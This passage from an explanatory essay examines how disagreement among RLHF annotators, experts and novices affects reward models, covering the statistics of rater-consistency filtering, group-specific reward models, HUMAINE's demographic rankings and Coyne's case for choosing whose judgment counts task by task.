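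Their abstract reports that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11%. The 18.6% matches the two counts combined (28 out of 150), which would include flips caused by removing the consistent raters. It would also match 17 flips if the simulation covered only about 91 prompts. Removing a random half of the raters would flip some close votes too, so even the 11% isn't purely an effect of consistency.

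The abstract also says that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points. That is the gap between the two halves, with the more consistent raters judging prompts to be more harmful. By the composition identity, dropping the less consistent half raises the pool's average by about half as much:

0.5 × 13.2 = 6.6 points

This is still a large change, and it makes the pool stricter. One reason may be how the study measures inconsistency. The score measures how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, such as child harm, relative to random sets of their own ratings, rather than comparing their answers to a repeated question. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater who tells them apart may look inconsistent, while someone who rates nearly every prompt about child harm close to 100 may look consistent.

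Screening raters by profile would not solve the problem, because traits such as age, education and politics barely predict inconsistency. Even a perfect profile of each rater would explain little, since stable differences between raters make up only about 11% of the remaining variation in Ghafouri and colleagues' model, compared with about half for differences between themes.

Such screening could still change the ratings. Li and colleagues found that more educated raters tended to give lower harm ratings, and people with more experience of online toxicity higher ones. Admitting only graduates could therefore make the ratings more lenient without making them more consistent. The effect would probably be small, since all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Neither study tested professional expertise, so a medical qualification may still predict accuracy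 on medical questions.

Repeating items is a more direct test. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats can expose careless answers, but a novice who always chooses the more polished response would still pass.

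### Separate models for each group

Post-stratification sets the mix of rater groups before training and gives a single reward for each output. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model to each group and combine the models' scores afterwards. If the pipeline didn't record the groups, the developer can use EM-DPO to try to infer them.

This allows rules that no weighted average can express. Suppose the two groups' models score three answers to a question about medication:

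| Answer | Expert score | Novice score | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dense | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Correct and clear | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Friendly, with the wrong dose | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Averaging expert and novice scores equally selects the answer with the wrong dose. The developer could instead reject any answer that experts score below 7 and choose the novices' favourite among the rest, which is the correct and clear one. If the target changes, the developer can change the rule without refitting the group models, but still needs to retrain the language model.

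*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two other rules. Jury learning, from 2022, models every annotator and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions. The other gives priority in training to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst.

Averaging the groups' scores requires a common scale, which separately fitted Bradley–Terry models don't provide. The cut-off rule doesn't need a common scale because it never compares an expert score with a novice one.

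The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project at the research platform Prolific in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. The researchers recruited by age, ethnicity and politics and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 groups. With 2,000 comparisons in a group, each chatbot appears about 143 times on average, which gives its win rate a standard error of about four percentage points.

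To reduce this noise, Petrova and colleagues fitted one model to all the groups together. It gives each chatbot an overall score plus an adjustment for each group, and pulls the adjustments towards zero when the evidence is weak. Weighting the adjustments by census shares then produces a ranking for the whole population. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral chatbot ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

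Finding out whether groups disagree takes less data than modelling each group's preferences. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that tracing disagreement to groups of annotators typically takes no more than 20 annotators. But to train a reward model, a developer needs each group's preferences across the full range of prompts, and paying experts to cover that range is expensive.

### Choosing the target mix

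In the running example, the new model's win rate is 65% if only novices count, 55% if the groups count equally and 45% if only experts count. More votes would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which one to use when deciding whether to release the model. Liu and colleagues similarly see the choice of what to estimate as the central challenge in modeling raters who differ.

HUMAINE could take its target from the census because it was designed to describe the public. No equivalent source exists for the right share of experts. If 1% of a chatbot's users are doctors, weighting raters to match the user population would leave doctors with almost no influence, even on medical answers.

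The case for experts is strongest on questions with checkable answers. A wrong dose is dangerous however many people like the reply that recommends it. But this argument applies only to what the experts know. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies all had the right credentials and still disagreed about what a good reply was.

A doctor has no special claim to know how long or how warm an answer should be, because these are matters of taste. Contested values also raise a question of legitimacy. Coyne argues that a representative group can have some authority to settle such questions because of whom it represents, even if it has no special knowledge. If a developer relies on this argument but removes raters for disagreeing with the company or with one another, the group is no longer representative and the argument no longer applies, a kind of contradiction Coyne calls "self-defeat".

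Representative users can also miss things that matter to them, as lay raters often did when a reply endorsed a distressed poster's version of events.

These arguments favour choosing the target by task, which is what Coyne recommends. The examples below are Coyne's.

| Question | Whose judgment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion |
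| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | A sample of the community | The community's standards determine the answer |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A representative group with authority to decide | The fact is clear, but whether to decline is a question of democratic legitimacy |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | The designers, through raters who follow their preferences | No answer is correct, and the product belongs to the company |

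The last row is the most debatable. Coyne accepts that raters may know more than designers about what customers like, and a company that wants satisfied users has a practical reason to ask raters. But designers have often used raters to extend their own preferences. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

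Choosing by task means asking separate questions. A single vote on which medical answer is better mixes accuracy with style, and no weighting can separate them afterwards. The developer could ask doctors which answer is accurate and users which is clearer, but would then have to decide how much clarity is worth a small loss of accuracy. Coyne acknowledges that this decision also raises the question of whose judgment should count.

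Any target mix with less than 75% experts puts the new model ahead, so a developer who sets the target after seeing the votes can pick the winner. Setting it beforehand prevents this. If the developer also publishes both groups' averages, anyone who favours a different mix can calculate the result themselves.
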